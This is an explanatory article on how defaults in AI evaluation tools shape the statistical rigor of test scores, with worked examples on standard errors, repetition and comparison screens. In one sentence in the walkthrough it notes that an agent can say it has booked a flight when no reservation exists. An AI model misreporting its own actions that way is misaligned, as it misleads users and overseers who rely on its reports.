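# How defaults in evaluation tools shape the statistical rigor of AI testing

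## What does an evaluation tool do, and what would rigorous testing require?

An AI evaluation, or "eval", is a test of an AI system. Someone gives the system an input, usually one of many, and applies a grading rule to the outputs to produce a score. Developers use these scores to compare models, government institutes use them to assess risks, such as whether a system could help with cyberattacks, and product teams use them to check that a new version of a chatbot is no worse than the last.

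Most of the work in an evaluation is the same whatever the subject: sending the inputs, collecting the outputs, grading them, adding up the grades, and showing the total. Several organizations therefore publish software that does this work, called an evaluation tool, harness or framework. Examples are Inspect, which the UK government's AI Security Institute develops, LangChain's LangSmith, Braintrust, and Pydantic Evals. Each tool has defaults, which are what it does when the user sets nothing. A team that accepts every default still gets a score, but how far that score can be trusted depends partly on settings the team never looked at.

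Ordinary software tests have less of this problem because ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, while language models often don't. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing AI Evals* gives the example of an imaginary app that can write a different motto for the same company on each request. Yet *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* says that evaluation pipelines often treat models as if they were deterministic.

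### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a clothing shop wants to know how often its support chatbot answers correctly. Its team writes 100 customer questions, each with a reference answer. For example, the reference answer to "How long do I have to return a coat?" is "30 days". The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* divides an evaluation like this into a dataset (the questions and reference answers), a solver (whatever produces the chatbot's reply) and a scorer.

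The team has to supply the questions, or items, and Inspect runs all of them unless the user sets a limit. Where the items come from matters more than any setting. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, on the grounds that early changes to a product have large effects, which small samples can detect. This is sensible for finding bugs, but past failures are probably harder than the shop's normal traffic, so a score of 80% on them wouldn't mean that 80% of customers get a correct answer.

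Next the tool sends each question to the chatbot. Users can choose the instructions around the question, the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's wording is), how much the model reasons before it replies, and how many times the tool sends each question. They can also leave all of these unset. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai* reference, the default reasoning effort varies by provider and model, so users who don't set it leave the choice to the company that serves the model. LangSmith runs each item once by default. It calls a second run of the same item a repetition, while other tools call it an epoch or a trial.

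The tool then records the output, which is just text if the chatbot only talks. If the chatbot can also issue refunds, the tool needs to record both what Anthropic calls the transcript, which is everything the system wrote and did, and the outcome, which is the state of the database afterwards. An agent can say it has booked a flight when no reservation exists, so the team has to decide which of the two to grade. Some calls will also crash, and Inspect by default fails the run at the first error. Inspect's text-matching scorers count an empty reply as a wrong answer, not a crash.

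Small settings in the scorer can flip a grade. Say the chatbot answers the coat question with "You can return it within 30 days of delivery." The UK AI Security Institute's *Scorers* guide lists a rule called `includes()`, which looks for the reference answer anywhere in the reply and would pass this one. Another rule, `match()`, looks only at the end of the reply unless the user sets a different position, so it would fail this reply for ending in "delivery". Both rules would fail a reply of "a month", and `includes()` would wrongly pass a reply saying the limit used to be 30 days and is now 14. The usual alternative is a judge model, a second language model that grades the reply. It handles paraphrase better but makes errors of its own. LangSmith has no default scorer, so the team has to supply one.

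Averaging scores involves a choice, because it gives every question the same weight. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, 80 correct answers out of 100 make 80%, and a question about opening hours counts as much as one about a disputed refund. If the user has asked for each question to be repeated, Inspect first averages the repeated scores for each question by default, but the user can choose the most common score or the best one instead.

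The last thing an evaluation tool does is display the results. By default, most of Inspect's scorers report accuracy with a standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Where there is room for only one number, as in the list of past runs, Inspect shows the first metric of the first score, which is typically the accuracy alone, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* guide. LangSmith's screen for comparing two versions of a product colors results red where the new version did worse and green where it did better, with a count of each at the top of the column. LangChain's *How to compare experiment results*, which describes this screen, does not mention an interval or any test of whether the difference exceeds chance.

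### Three kinds of default

Some of these defaults are easier to override than others. Some are simply preset values. LangChain's *evaluate* reference, for example, lists a default of 1 for `num_repetitions`, so a team that wants five repetitions only has to change that number. Pydantic and Braintrust also default to a single run.

Other defaults leave a useful feature off until the user turns it on. Suppose the shop's 100 questions are really 25 questions in four phrasings each. A chatbot that knows the returns policy will tend to get all four versions right, so the team learns less from those four answers than from answers to four unrelated questions. A clustered standard error accounts for this similarity. Inspect can compute one, but the standard error that comes with its scorers doesn't account for the grouping. To get the clustered version, the user has to replace the scorer's list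 of metrics with one that names the groups, which requires someone on the team to know that the feature exists and that their data need it. Repetition is also effectively off when the default count is one, although LangChain tells users that several repetitions give a more accurate estimate because model outputs vary.

The remaining defaults are missing features. If a comparison screen has no interval, no setting will add one, so the team has to export the scores and do the statistics elsewhere. I don't expect many teams to notice these gaps, because nothing on the screen indicates them.

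### From 80 out of 100 to an interval

The shop cares less about its 100 test questions than about what customers will ask next month. To connect the two, Anthropic researcher Evan Miller, in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. The goal is to estimate the average score over that whole population, and the 80% is one such estimate. Another 100 questions from the same population might have given 77% or 84%.

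The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the population average. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. For the chatbot, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 100 gives 0.0016, and the square root of that is 0.04, or 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 72% to 88%. The "95%" describes the method: if the team repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the population average.

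Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, halving it takes four times as many questions. The shop would need 400 questions to bring the standard error down to 2 points and 1,600 to bring it down to 1. With only 20 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 9 points and an interval from roughly 62% to 98%.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the four phrasings of each question always passed or failed together, the 100 items would give only as much information as 25, and the standard error would be 8 points instead of 4. The formula also works poorly for scores near 0 or 100%. A chatbot that passes 30 tests out of 30 gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the team can be certain about every future question. For right-or-wrong scores, the UK AI Security Institute recommends the Wilson interval, which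 stays between 0 and 100% and behaves better in small samples. For 30 out of 30, it gives about 89% to 100%. For 80 out of 100, it gives about 71% to 87%, which is close to the simple formula's result, so the simple formula is adequate for the shop.

### Where the variation comes from

The shop's score could have come out differently for four reasons.

- **Choice of items.** A different hundred questions would have contained more easy ones, or fewer.
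- **Model randomness.** The chatbot may answer a question correctly today and wrongly tomorrow; according to NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network on AI measurement, outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of the way providers process requests in batches.
- **Grader.** Another scoring rule or judge model would pass a different set of replies, and *CyclicJudge* (2026), which splits the variance of scores into item, generation and judge components, reports a substantial judge component for every model it covers.
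- **Configuration.** A different but equally reasonable prompt format, sampling setting or method of extracting the answer can change the result; *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) cites work by Baumann and colleagues on 37 tasks in which language models labeled data, where about 31% of hypothesis tests led to a wrong conclusion depending on the configuration.

The standard error above covers the first two of these together. Miller splits the score on an item into the average that the system would reach on that item over endless tries and a random deviation from it. The variance of the overall estimate (the square of its standard error) is then

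( variance of the item averages + average variance of the random deviations ) / n

and the ordinary formula captures the sum even when each item runs only once. A grader that is always too lenient is another matter. So is a prompt that confuses the model on every item. Both shift the whole set of scores, and the scatter between items, which is all the formula has to work with, need not show it.

### Matching the uncertainty to the claim

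NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report results with standard errors or intervals. This is good advice, but a correctly calculated interval can still leave out uncertainty that is relevant to a team's claim. For judging defaults, rigor means that the uncertainty a team reports matches the claim it makes.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that are often confused when a result is reported as a single percentage. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the test's fixed set of items. Generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar items the test could have included. The simple standard error suits generalized accuracy. It is too large for benchmark accuracy, as *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, points out. Two models can differ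 significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

If a chatbot always gets the same 80 of 100 benchmark questions right, its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty, but its accuracy on customers' questions in general is still uncertain by 4 points. If a second chatbot has an 80% chance of getting each question right, even its accuracy on these 100 is uncertain by 4 points. A single run can't distinguish the two, which is one reason to ask each question more than once.

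The reliability of a claim also depends on what the claim is about. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied 22 benchmarks for AI agents. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its outputs into actions. For each kind of claim, the paper computed a reliability coefficient, which is the variance due to real differences divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to incidental features of the test. A value of 1 would mean that incidental features contributed no variance. The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for rankings of complete agents, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for rankings of the models inside them. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the coefficient for models by at most 0.097, because too few scaffolds were tested. The same scores can therefore be reliable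 enough for a shop choosing between two finished chatbots but not for someone judging the underlying models.

| What the shop might claim | Variation that the uncertainty has to cover |
| --- | --- |
| "80 of 100 answers passed in Tuesday's run" | None; this is a count |
| "The chatbot passes on these 100 questions 80% of the time" | Model randomness |
| "It would pass on 80% of questions like these" | Model randomness, choice of items |
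| "It gives correct answers to 80% of questions like these" | The same, plus the grader |
| "The model inside it is better than a rival model" | The same, plus configuration |

Some useful tests don't need a confidence interval. For simple rule-based checks, Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* recommends using a fixed set of 10 to 30 handwritten inputs, aiming for a 100% pass rate, and stopping to fix whatever fails. These tests don't need an interval because a failure should be fixed whatever the wider population of inputs looks like. But if the team then advertises that its chatbot never gets these things wrong, it is making a claim about all the questions customers might ask. Even if the 30 inputs had been drawn at random from those questions, passing all 30 would be compatible with a true pass rate of 89%.

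## What do the main tools do when the user changes nothing?

Most evaluation tools run each item once by default and report an average. Of the eleven tools in the table below, five document a default of one run per item, and only one documents a default of several. Two print a standard error by default, and both are mainly for benchmarking models rather than testing products.

LM Evaluation Harness is an open-source program that runs published benchmarks on language models, and HELM is a similar project from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Promptfoo tests prompts and AI products from the command line. Phoenix, from the company Arize, and Langfuse are observability platforms, which record what a deployed AI product does and can score those records automatically. Both also let teams run tests before release. The French AI developer Mistral includes evaluation functions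 in its programming kit. Verifiers, from the company Prime Intellect, runs models through packaged tasks called environments.

The entries come from documentation read in December 2026, except those for Langfuse and for LangSmith's comparison screen. Langfuse's entries come from posts published in November 2025, and the information on LangSmith's comparison screen comes from an older version of its documentation. "None mentioned" means the documentation describes no error bar, and a dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

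| Tool | Runs per item | Error bar unasked | Grader | How results or changes appear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | 1 | Standard error, with most scorers | Set in the task | One number per run in the list of past runs |
| LM Evaluation Harness | 1 | Standard error | Set in the task | Table of scores |
| HELM | 1 trial in its published commands | — | Set by the benchmark | Web page of results |
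| LangSmith | 1 | None mentioned | None | Red and green items, counts of better and worse |
| Braintrust | 1 | None mentioned | None preset, but the starter code includes one | Red and green items, counts, an overall grade |
| Promptfoo | Optional setting | None mentioned | Checks that the user writes | Failure signal below a 100% pass rate |
| Phoenix | Optional setting | None mentioned | User supplies it | Score of each run, and the average |
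| Pydantic Evals | 1 | None mentioned | User supplies it | Averages |
| Mistral | Optional setting | Standard deviation, if the user asks for several runs | User supplies it | Distributions of scores |
| Langfuse | — | — | — | Red and green changes in score, cost and speed |
| Verifiers | 3, on 5 items | None mentioned | Set in the environment | Aggregate scores |

### One run, unless someone asks for more

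Inspect's `--epochs` setting, which controls how many times each question is run, defaults to 1, according to UK AISI's *Options*. LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference* lists the same default for `repeats`. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Entry Points*, `repeats` only affects tasks where the model writes text. On many multiple-choice benchmarks, the harness instead compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, so there is no random wording to resample.

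HELM's commands use "trial" differently. A train trial is one random draw of the worked examples in the prompt. The template in Stanford CRFM's *Reproducing Leaderboards* sets the maximum number of items to 1,000 and the number of train trials to 1, so a leaderboard score made this way depends on one set of worked examples.

Braintrust runs each item once by default. Teams can change the number of runs for the whole experiment or for individual items, so a team could run its questions about disputed refunds five times and those about opening hours once.

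The companies behind these tools know that a single run is weak evidence. Arize's *Repetitions* tells users that one execution cannot show whether a change makes their product better or worse. Mistral's *Reduce variance with multiple generations* warns that one output per input may be unreliable if the task is non-deterministic, and LangChain's *How to evaluate with repetitions* recommends repetition for systems that vary a lot, such as agents. Cost is a plausible reason that repetition is still off by default. According to LangChain, each repetition in LangSmith re-runs both the product and every scorer, so three repetitions triple the bill for the product and for any judge model.

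Verifiers is the exception, with a default of three rollouts (its word for runs) per item, which Prime Intellect chose partly to help users measure variance. But the default number of items is only five, so the user gets 15 outputs on five questions. Suppose the model's true pass rate is 80%. If it has an 80% chance of passing every question, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. If it always passes some questions and always fails the others, the standard error is about 18 points, because repeating a question gives the same result each time. Running 15 different questions once each would also produce 15 outputs, with a standard error of about 10 points in both cases. Developers can set other defaults for their environments, and Prime Intellect's example of how to do so uses 100 items and five rollouts.

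Asking for repetitions doesn't necessarily produce an error bar. Pydantic Evals averages the runs of each item and then averages those averages, according to Pydantic's *Multi-Run Evaluation*. This gives every item the same weight even if some of its runs crashed, but the result still has no error bar. Phoenix also shows an average, next to the score of the run on screen. Mistral's kit adds a standard deviation across the runs of each item. This measures how much the model's score on one question varies between runs, which helps find unreliable answers, but it isn't a standard error for the overall score.

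### Error bars that stay on, and error bars that disappear

LM Evaluation Harness computes standard errors by default, using a method called the bootstrap. It draws a new set of scores at random from the scores it already has, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and takes the average. It repeats this 100,000 times unless the user changes the number, and measures how much the average varies. Setting the number to zero turns the standard error off.

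Inspect's standard error is easier to lose by accident. Each scorer comes with a list of metrics that includes it, but any list the user gives for the task replaces the scorer's list completely. A team that adds one metric therefore loses both the accuracy and the standard error unless it names them again, as the UK AI Security Institute tells users to do. Teams also have to edit the list to get a confidence interval, which Inspect can compute but most scorers don't include.

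Inspect's list of past runs does not show the standard error of the headline score, but the log still contains it. When a team exports its results as a data table, the standard error has its own column.

### What the quickstarts run

Most of the product-testing tools have no preset dataset or grader, so a new user is likely to start from the sample code in the documentation, which makes that code a kind of default too.

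The grader in Braintrust's *Create experiments* depends on the user's programming language. The TypeScript and Python examples use one scorer, Factuality, which uses a judge model to compare each answer with the reference. The Go, Ruby, Java and C# examples use exact match on a single item whose input is "example input". If one team tested the shop chatbot with the Python example's grader and another with the Java example's, the judge model would probably accept the chatbot's full-sentence answer about returning a coat, but exact match would fail it.

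If the chatbot throws an error, Braintrust's C# software by default gives the item a score of zero and continues the evaluation, so a network outage lowers the score in the same way as a wrong answer. Inspect stops at the first error by default, which is more annoying but avoids counting errors as wrong answers.

LangChain's sample code for LangSmith copies a public dataset, grades by exact match (ignoring capitalization) and tests a stand-in function that answers "Yes" to everything. Another example limits the run to five items. None of the examples sets the number of repetitions, and the code prints one line, a link to the results page.

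Pydantic shows users how to repeat items, but its example has two items, "Say hello" and "Say goodbye", and uses code that converts text to capitals in place of an AI system. The code gives the same output every time, so the example doesn't show any variation between repeats.

Mistral's example is closer to a real test. It sends a model two questions, the capital of France and the sum of 2 and 2, three times each at a temperature of 0.9, and sets an accuracy goal of at least 0.5. The scorer checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply, so "14" would count as a correct answer to 2 + 2. This doesn't matter in a demonstration, but a team that reuses the scorer with its own questions will have the same problem.

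The benchmarking tools use shortened versions of real benchmarks to save time. LM Evaluation Harness' *Quickstart* runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on 100 items of HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how an everyday situation continues. A sample results table below the command shows an accuracy of 0.2891 ± 0.0045, where the second number is a standard error. The formula for right-or-wrong scores gives a standard error of 0.0045 for about 10,000 items, but about 0.045 for the 100 items in the command. A reader who sees the command and the table together could easily conclude that 100 items measure accuracy to within half a percentage point.

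The LM Evaluation Harness quickstart tells users to remove the limit for a full evaluation, and the *CLI Reference* marks it "For testing only."

Stanford CRFM's *Quick Start* for HELM is even smaller. It runs GPT-2 on 10 philosophy questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions, and opens the results in a web page. A model that guesses at random would score 50% or more on 10 such questions about 8% of the time.

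HELM picks items in random order, according to a Stanford CRFM tutorial. For a quick check of a code change, Braintrust suggests running the first 20 items, which may all cover the same topic if the team sorted its file that way. Braintrust also has a random-sample option, which is the better choice for such a check.

Ten items can be reasonable if the user needs only a rough answer. Stanford CRFM's *Efficient Benchmarking* describes a trade-off between how accurately users need to know a model's rank and how long they want to wait, and gives an example with 10 items in each of many test scenarios. The average over all scenarios is much more precise than the score on any one of them. The philosophy quickstart has only one scenario, so its score doesn't gain precision from averaging across scenarios.

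### Red, green and a baseline

Product teams mostly want to know whether a new version is better than the old one, and tool developers have put a lot of work into showing this. The tools usually compare the new version with the old one, called the baseline, and mark gains in green and losses in red, as LangChain's *Compare experiment results* describes for LangSmith.

Langfuse added this view in November 2025. *Baseline Support in Experiment Compare View* (Mayerhofer, 2025) describes it as a way to find regressions systematically without building spreadsheets. Langfuse (2025) advises users to check the summary charts first and then review the items that got worse, since an average gain of 4% can hide a 16% loss on critical cases.

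This is good advice for finding bugs, but counting the red and green items is riskier. Suppose the shop runs the same chatbot twice on 100 questions, and the chatbot has an 80% chance of answering each one correctly. The chance that it gets a question right the first time and wrong the second is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the reverse is equally likely. The screen will show about 16 regressions and 16 improvements although nothing has changed. The two counts will rarely match, and in about a third of such comparisons they will differ by six or more.

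If the chatbot instead always gets the same 80 questions right, the screen will show no changes. Most products are probably somewhere in between, and the shop can check how consistent its chatbot is by comparing two runs of the same version. If the shop has run several trials of each question, Braintrust's comparison screen can group them by question, which makes inconsistent answers easy to spot.

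Braintrust's *Compare experiments* gives each version an overall grade of Improvement, Regression, Tradeoff or Tie, not just colors and counts. The grade takes into account speed, cost, errors and load. But the documentation doesn't specify how large a difference must be to count as an improvement rather than a tie, and it mentions no interval or significance test.

Braintrust also chooses the baseline if the user doesn't. When version-control information is available, it uses the most recent experiment on the same code branch. If that run scored high by luck, an equally good new version will tend to look worse. A moving baseline can also hide a slow decline, because ten versions that each lose one point will each look roughly tied with the one before.

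Another Braintrust table lists all experiments in a project and highlights the best and worst on each score. If a chatbot had an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the best of ten runs would score about 86% on average. A team that picks the highlighted version and reports its score will usually overstate how good that version is.

In Braintrust's *Comparing experiments*, part of an online course for beginners, learners compare an "empathetic" chatbot with an "efficient" one and decide which to ship "based on actual numbers".

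Arize's commercial platform offers box plots, which show the spread of scores, as well as averages. According to *Compare experiments*, the plots show the median, quartiles and any outliers for each version. They are helpful for scores on a scale, such as ratings from 1 to 10. They are nearly useless for right-or-wrong scores, because a version that is right 80% of the time has the same median and quartiles as one that is right 90% of the time, all equal to 1. In an older copy of the page, Arize promised that comparing experiments would confirm whether improvements are "real, significant, or just noise". A box plot can't confirm that, because it shows how much individual scores vary, not how uncertain the difference between two averages is.

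### Pass thresholds in automatic checks

Many software teams run tests automatically whenever someone proposes a code change, a practice called continuous integration. Each test program returns a number, called the exit code, when it finishes. Any exit code other than zero normally counts as a failure and can block the change.

Promptfoo requires a 100% pass rate by default (*Command line*), so one failed test out of 100 triggers a failure code. Braintrust's command, by default, returns a failure code only if the evaluation crashes. Its add-on for GitHub, the code-hosting site, posts a comment listing improvements and regressions. If the shop's score fell from 80% to 40%, Braintrust would report the drop but let the change through, unless the team had written its own rule for what counts as a failure.

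Promptfoo's strict default suits tests that a product should never fail, but it works less well when outputs vary. If each of 30 tests has a 99% chance of passing, all 30 will pass only 74% of the time, so about a quarter of harmless changes will fail the check. Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the problem. A chatbot whose true pass rate is 80% will miss an 80% threshold on 100 questions about 44% of the time. A threshold well below the expected score would cause fewer false failures but miss more real declines. Reducing both kinds of error requires more data.

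Promptfoo can also re-run only the tests that failed last time. This saves time while a developer is fixing a bug, but adding the new passes to the old ones inflates the score. Suppose again that the chatbot has an 80% chance of passing each of 100 questions. It passes about 80 at first, then about 16 of the remaining 20 on the second try if promptfoo requests fresh replies instead of reusing stored ones. The combined total is about 96, even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

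Braintrust's option for working without reference answers also uses a threshold. A scorer compares each new output with the previous version's, and Braintrust tells users that a score above 50% means the new version is better on average. That is true of the items in the test, but 55 wins out of 100 is only one standard error above an even split, which is weak evidence that the new version is better for customers in general.

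### Scores from live traffic

After a product is released, an observability platform can keep scoring it. It records real conversations, sends some or all of them to a scorer, and charts the average score over time. Live conversations usually have no reference answer, so the scorer has to be a judge model, a simple rule, or user feedback.

Live traffic has one big advantage over a handwritten test set because it consists of what customers really ask. The chart still contains sampling noise. If the shop scores 100 conversations a day and the true pass rate stays at 80%, the daily standard error is 4 points, and the line will often move between the mid-70s and the mid-80s by chance. An alert for any day below 75% would go off on about 9% of days, or two to three times a month. With 400 conversations a day, false alarms would fall to less than 1% of days. A team that sees only the line can't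 tell whether each point is based on 100 conversations or 400.

*Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only four of the 57 open-source evaluation harnesses it examined can sample live traffic. The study did not cover closed commercial platforms, where the share could be much higher.

### Fifty-seven harnesses

Zhao and colleagues' study is the broadest evidence on what evaluation tools can do. They started with 45 harnesses from a public, community-maintained list of machine-learning software, then searched GitHub for more using 25 phrases from those projects' own descriptions, such as "evaluation framework". They kept only projects that had evaluation as their core purpose, at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and some activity in the past 12 months. The final set includes Inspect, LM Evaluation Harness, HELM, promptfoo and DeepEval,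 along with tools for speech recognition and robotics.

Of the 57 harnesses, 55 can compute averages or similar summaries, but only 13 (22.8%) can quantify the uncertainty of those summaries. Five (8.8%) can alert users to a regression, the rarest reporting feature in the study. One passage in the paper lists uncertainty quantification among the features absent from more than 90% of harnesses, but by the paper's own count, 77.2% lack it.

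The 22.8% figure covers very different kinds of software. The paper sorts the harnesses into four groups and lists uncertainty quantification as missing from two of them: libraries that compute a single metric, and tools that probe one specific capability. Each of these two groups has 12 members. If "missing" means that no member has the feature, all 13 harnesses that quantify uncertainty are among the other 33, which are general benchmark suites and full evaluation platforms. The share among these 33, the tools most like those in the table, would then be about 39%.

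These figures count the features a harness supports, whether or not they are on by default. Two authors independently read each harness's documentation, checked the source code or ran parts of the software where the documentation was unclear, and then settled their disagreements. They defined uncertainty quantification as estimating confidence bounds around an overall score, either with the bootstrap or with prediction-powered inference, a method that combines labeled and unlabeled data. LM Evaluation Harness, the paper's example of the feature, prints a standard error every time, but a harness that made the same calculation optional would also have counted under this definition.

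The share of harnesses that show uncertainty by default is therefore probably lower than 22.8%. It could also be higher, because the definition names only two methods and might exclude a tool that prints a standard error from the simple formula.

The definition of regression alerting is stricter. The harness must automatically compare new results with past ones and raise an alert when a score falls below a set level. A red and green comparison screen wouldn't qualify on its own, since someone has to open it.

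Zhao and colleagues also collected 19,638 problem reports and feature requests from the harnesses' GitHub pages. They labeled a random sample of 377 by hand and used a language model to classify the rest. Of the 16,560 that concerned running evaluations, 24.3% came from missing features, 20.3% from poor documentation and 17.2% from missing checks on inputs and outputs. Configuration errors, a category that includes inappropriate defaults, made up about 7%.

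That 7% is not evidence that defaults do little harm, because a user who never sees an error bar has no reason to report that a difference was noise. According to the paper, a missing capability of this kind keeps a whole class of defects out of the issue tracker. Even a user who changes a default may not notice when the change fails. COMET, a tool for grading translations, accepted a setting for one of its mathematical functions, but two of its models kept using the default function. The scores still looked plausible, and no error message appeared.

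## What does a single run leave out, and what does repetition add?

A single run can't show which of the chatbot's replies would have been different on another try, but repeating the questions can. Repetition also makes the score more precise, though the gain is often small for a single score.

### Why the same question gets different replies

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Lowering a setting called temperature favors the more probable tokens, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable one. In theory, the same question then always gets the same reply.

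In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that an open-weight Qwen model, asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

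The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. That size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the shop can't control. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice.

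Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The new calculations were slower, and in a separate test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a program for serving models. Teams that run their own models can turn on such a mode, but with a hosted model they depend on the provider to offer it.

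Even a repeatable reply is only one of the replies the chatbot might have given. If the team changes a word in the instructions, many replies will probably differ, and some grades will change by chance.

Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the test measures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for a coding agent that solved 31.4% of its tasks at temperature 1 and only 20.4% at temperature zero. A team that tests at zero and deploys at 1 may be testing a product that performs noticeably differently from the one it deploys.

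Agents also vary for other reasons, such as the timing of the tools they use, and small differences between runs have more steps to grow. Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs at temperature zero in which an agent had to change Django, a framework for building websites. The agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then one run continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

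### How far repetition can shrink the error

Let p_i be the chance that the chatbot passes item i on any one run. As in Miller's formula for a single run, the variance of the score has one part from the differences between items and one from the randomness of the model. A single pass-or-fail result has variance p_i(1 − p_i), and averaging K independent runs of the item divides that by K. For n independent items, this gives:

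Var(score) = Var(p_i) / n + E[ p_i(1 − p_i) ] / (nK)

Here E means the average over items. Var(p_i)/n is the item noise, which comes from testing these questions and not others. The rest is the run noise. More repetitions shrink only the run noise, while more items shrink both.

Suppose the shop's chatbot always passes 60 of its 100 questions and passes each of the other 40 half the time, for an average of 80%. The average of p_i² is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70, and subtracting 0.8² gives Var(p_i) = 0.06. The average of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. With one run per question, the variance of the average score is (0.06 + 0.10)/100, so the standard error is 4.0 points. Five runs per question would reduce it to 2.8 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 2.4.

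The 4.0 is what the simple formula gives for any score of 80% on 100 questions, however the variance divides between items and runs. A single run can't show how much of that uncertainty would go away with repetition, and the answer can be anything from none to all of it:

| Chatbot with an 80% average on 100 questions | Standard error, 1 run | 5 runs | Unlimited runs | Chance that two single runs differ by 3 points or more |
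| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always passes 80, always fails 20 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0% |
| Always passes 60, passes 40 half the time | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 58% |
| Has an 80% chance on every question | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 66% |

The last column shows the effect most likely to mislead a product team. If the shop tests the middle chatbot on Monday and again on Tuesday without changing anything, the score will move by 3 points or more about 58% of the time. A team that had edited the instructions on Monday evening would probably attribute that movement to the edit.

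### How much real systems vary

Scores on a single task can vary greatly from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that one agent earned between 0 and 19 of 28 points across three runs of the same task. On another task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 41 university data-science questions 100 times each at temperature 1. On some of the harder questions, a single run was almost equally likely to give a right or a wrong answer.

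An average over many tasks is steadier because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel. *Do Repetitions Matter?* (Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) reran eight models on the mathematics benchmark AI4Math. It described the number of repetitions needed for a reliable ranking as still unclear. Several studies from 2026 measured how much repetition helps.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3, and LeetCode's own judge marked the 15,840 programs. Using the formula above, they worked out how much narrower the confidence interval would be if they could repeat forever. For the median model the answer was 14%, and for the most variable one 23%. (They left two models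 out of these figures because of inconsistent settings.)

The gain was small because the models were mostly consistent. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repetition had little variation to average out. Repetition would help more with the shop's chatbot in the worked example, which sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong 40% of its questions. Its interval would narrow by as much as 39%.

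Zhou and colleagues note that the result applies to one kind of task at a low temperature. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) shows that temperature can change which kind of noise is larger. When Wang compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, item noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise was larger at 0.8. Total noise was about the same at both temperatures, as the formula suggests for a single score.

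Agents' scores seem to vary more between runs, at least for weaker agents. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs and feature requests for an agent to resolve. They ran each model in two scaffolds and at two temperatures, repeating each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at temperature zero, the standard deviation between runs was often above 1.5 points.

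These figures allow a rough comparison with LeetCode. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. For a score like that on 500 tasks, the simple formula gives a total standard error of 1.9 points. Run noise therefore made up about half the variance, and unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by about a third. The strongest model, Devstral 2, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so unlimited repetition would narrow its interval by about 14%, the same as for the median model on LeetCode. All three models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may be more consistent on these tasks.

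### Repetition helps comparisons most

A product team usually cares less about the score itself than about whether the new version beats the old one. Two versions of the same chatbot tend to do poorly on the same questions. If the team tests both on one set of questions, most of the item noise affects both scores equally and cancels out when the team subtracts one score from the other. The remaining noise is mainly run noise, which repetition can reduce.

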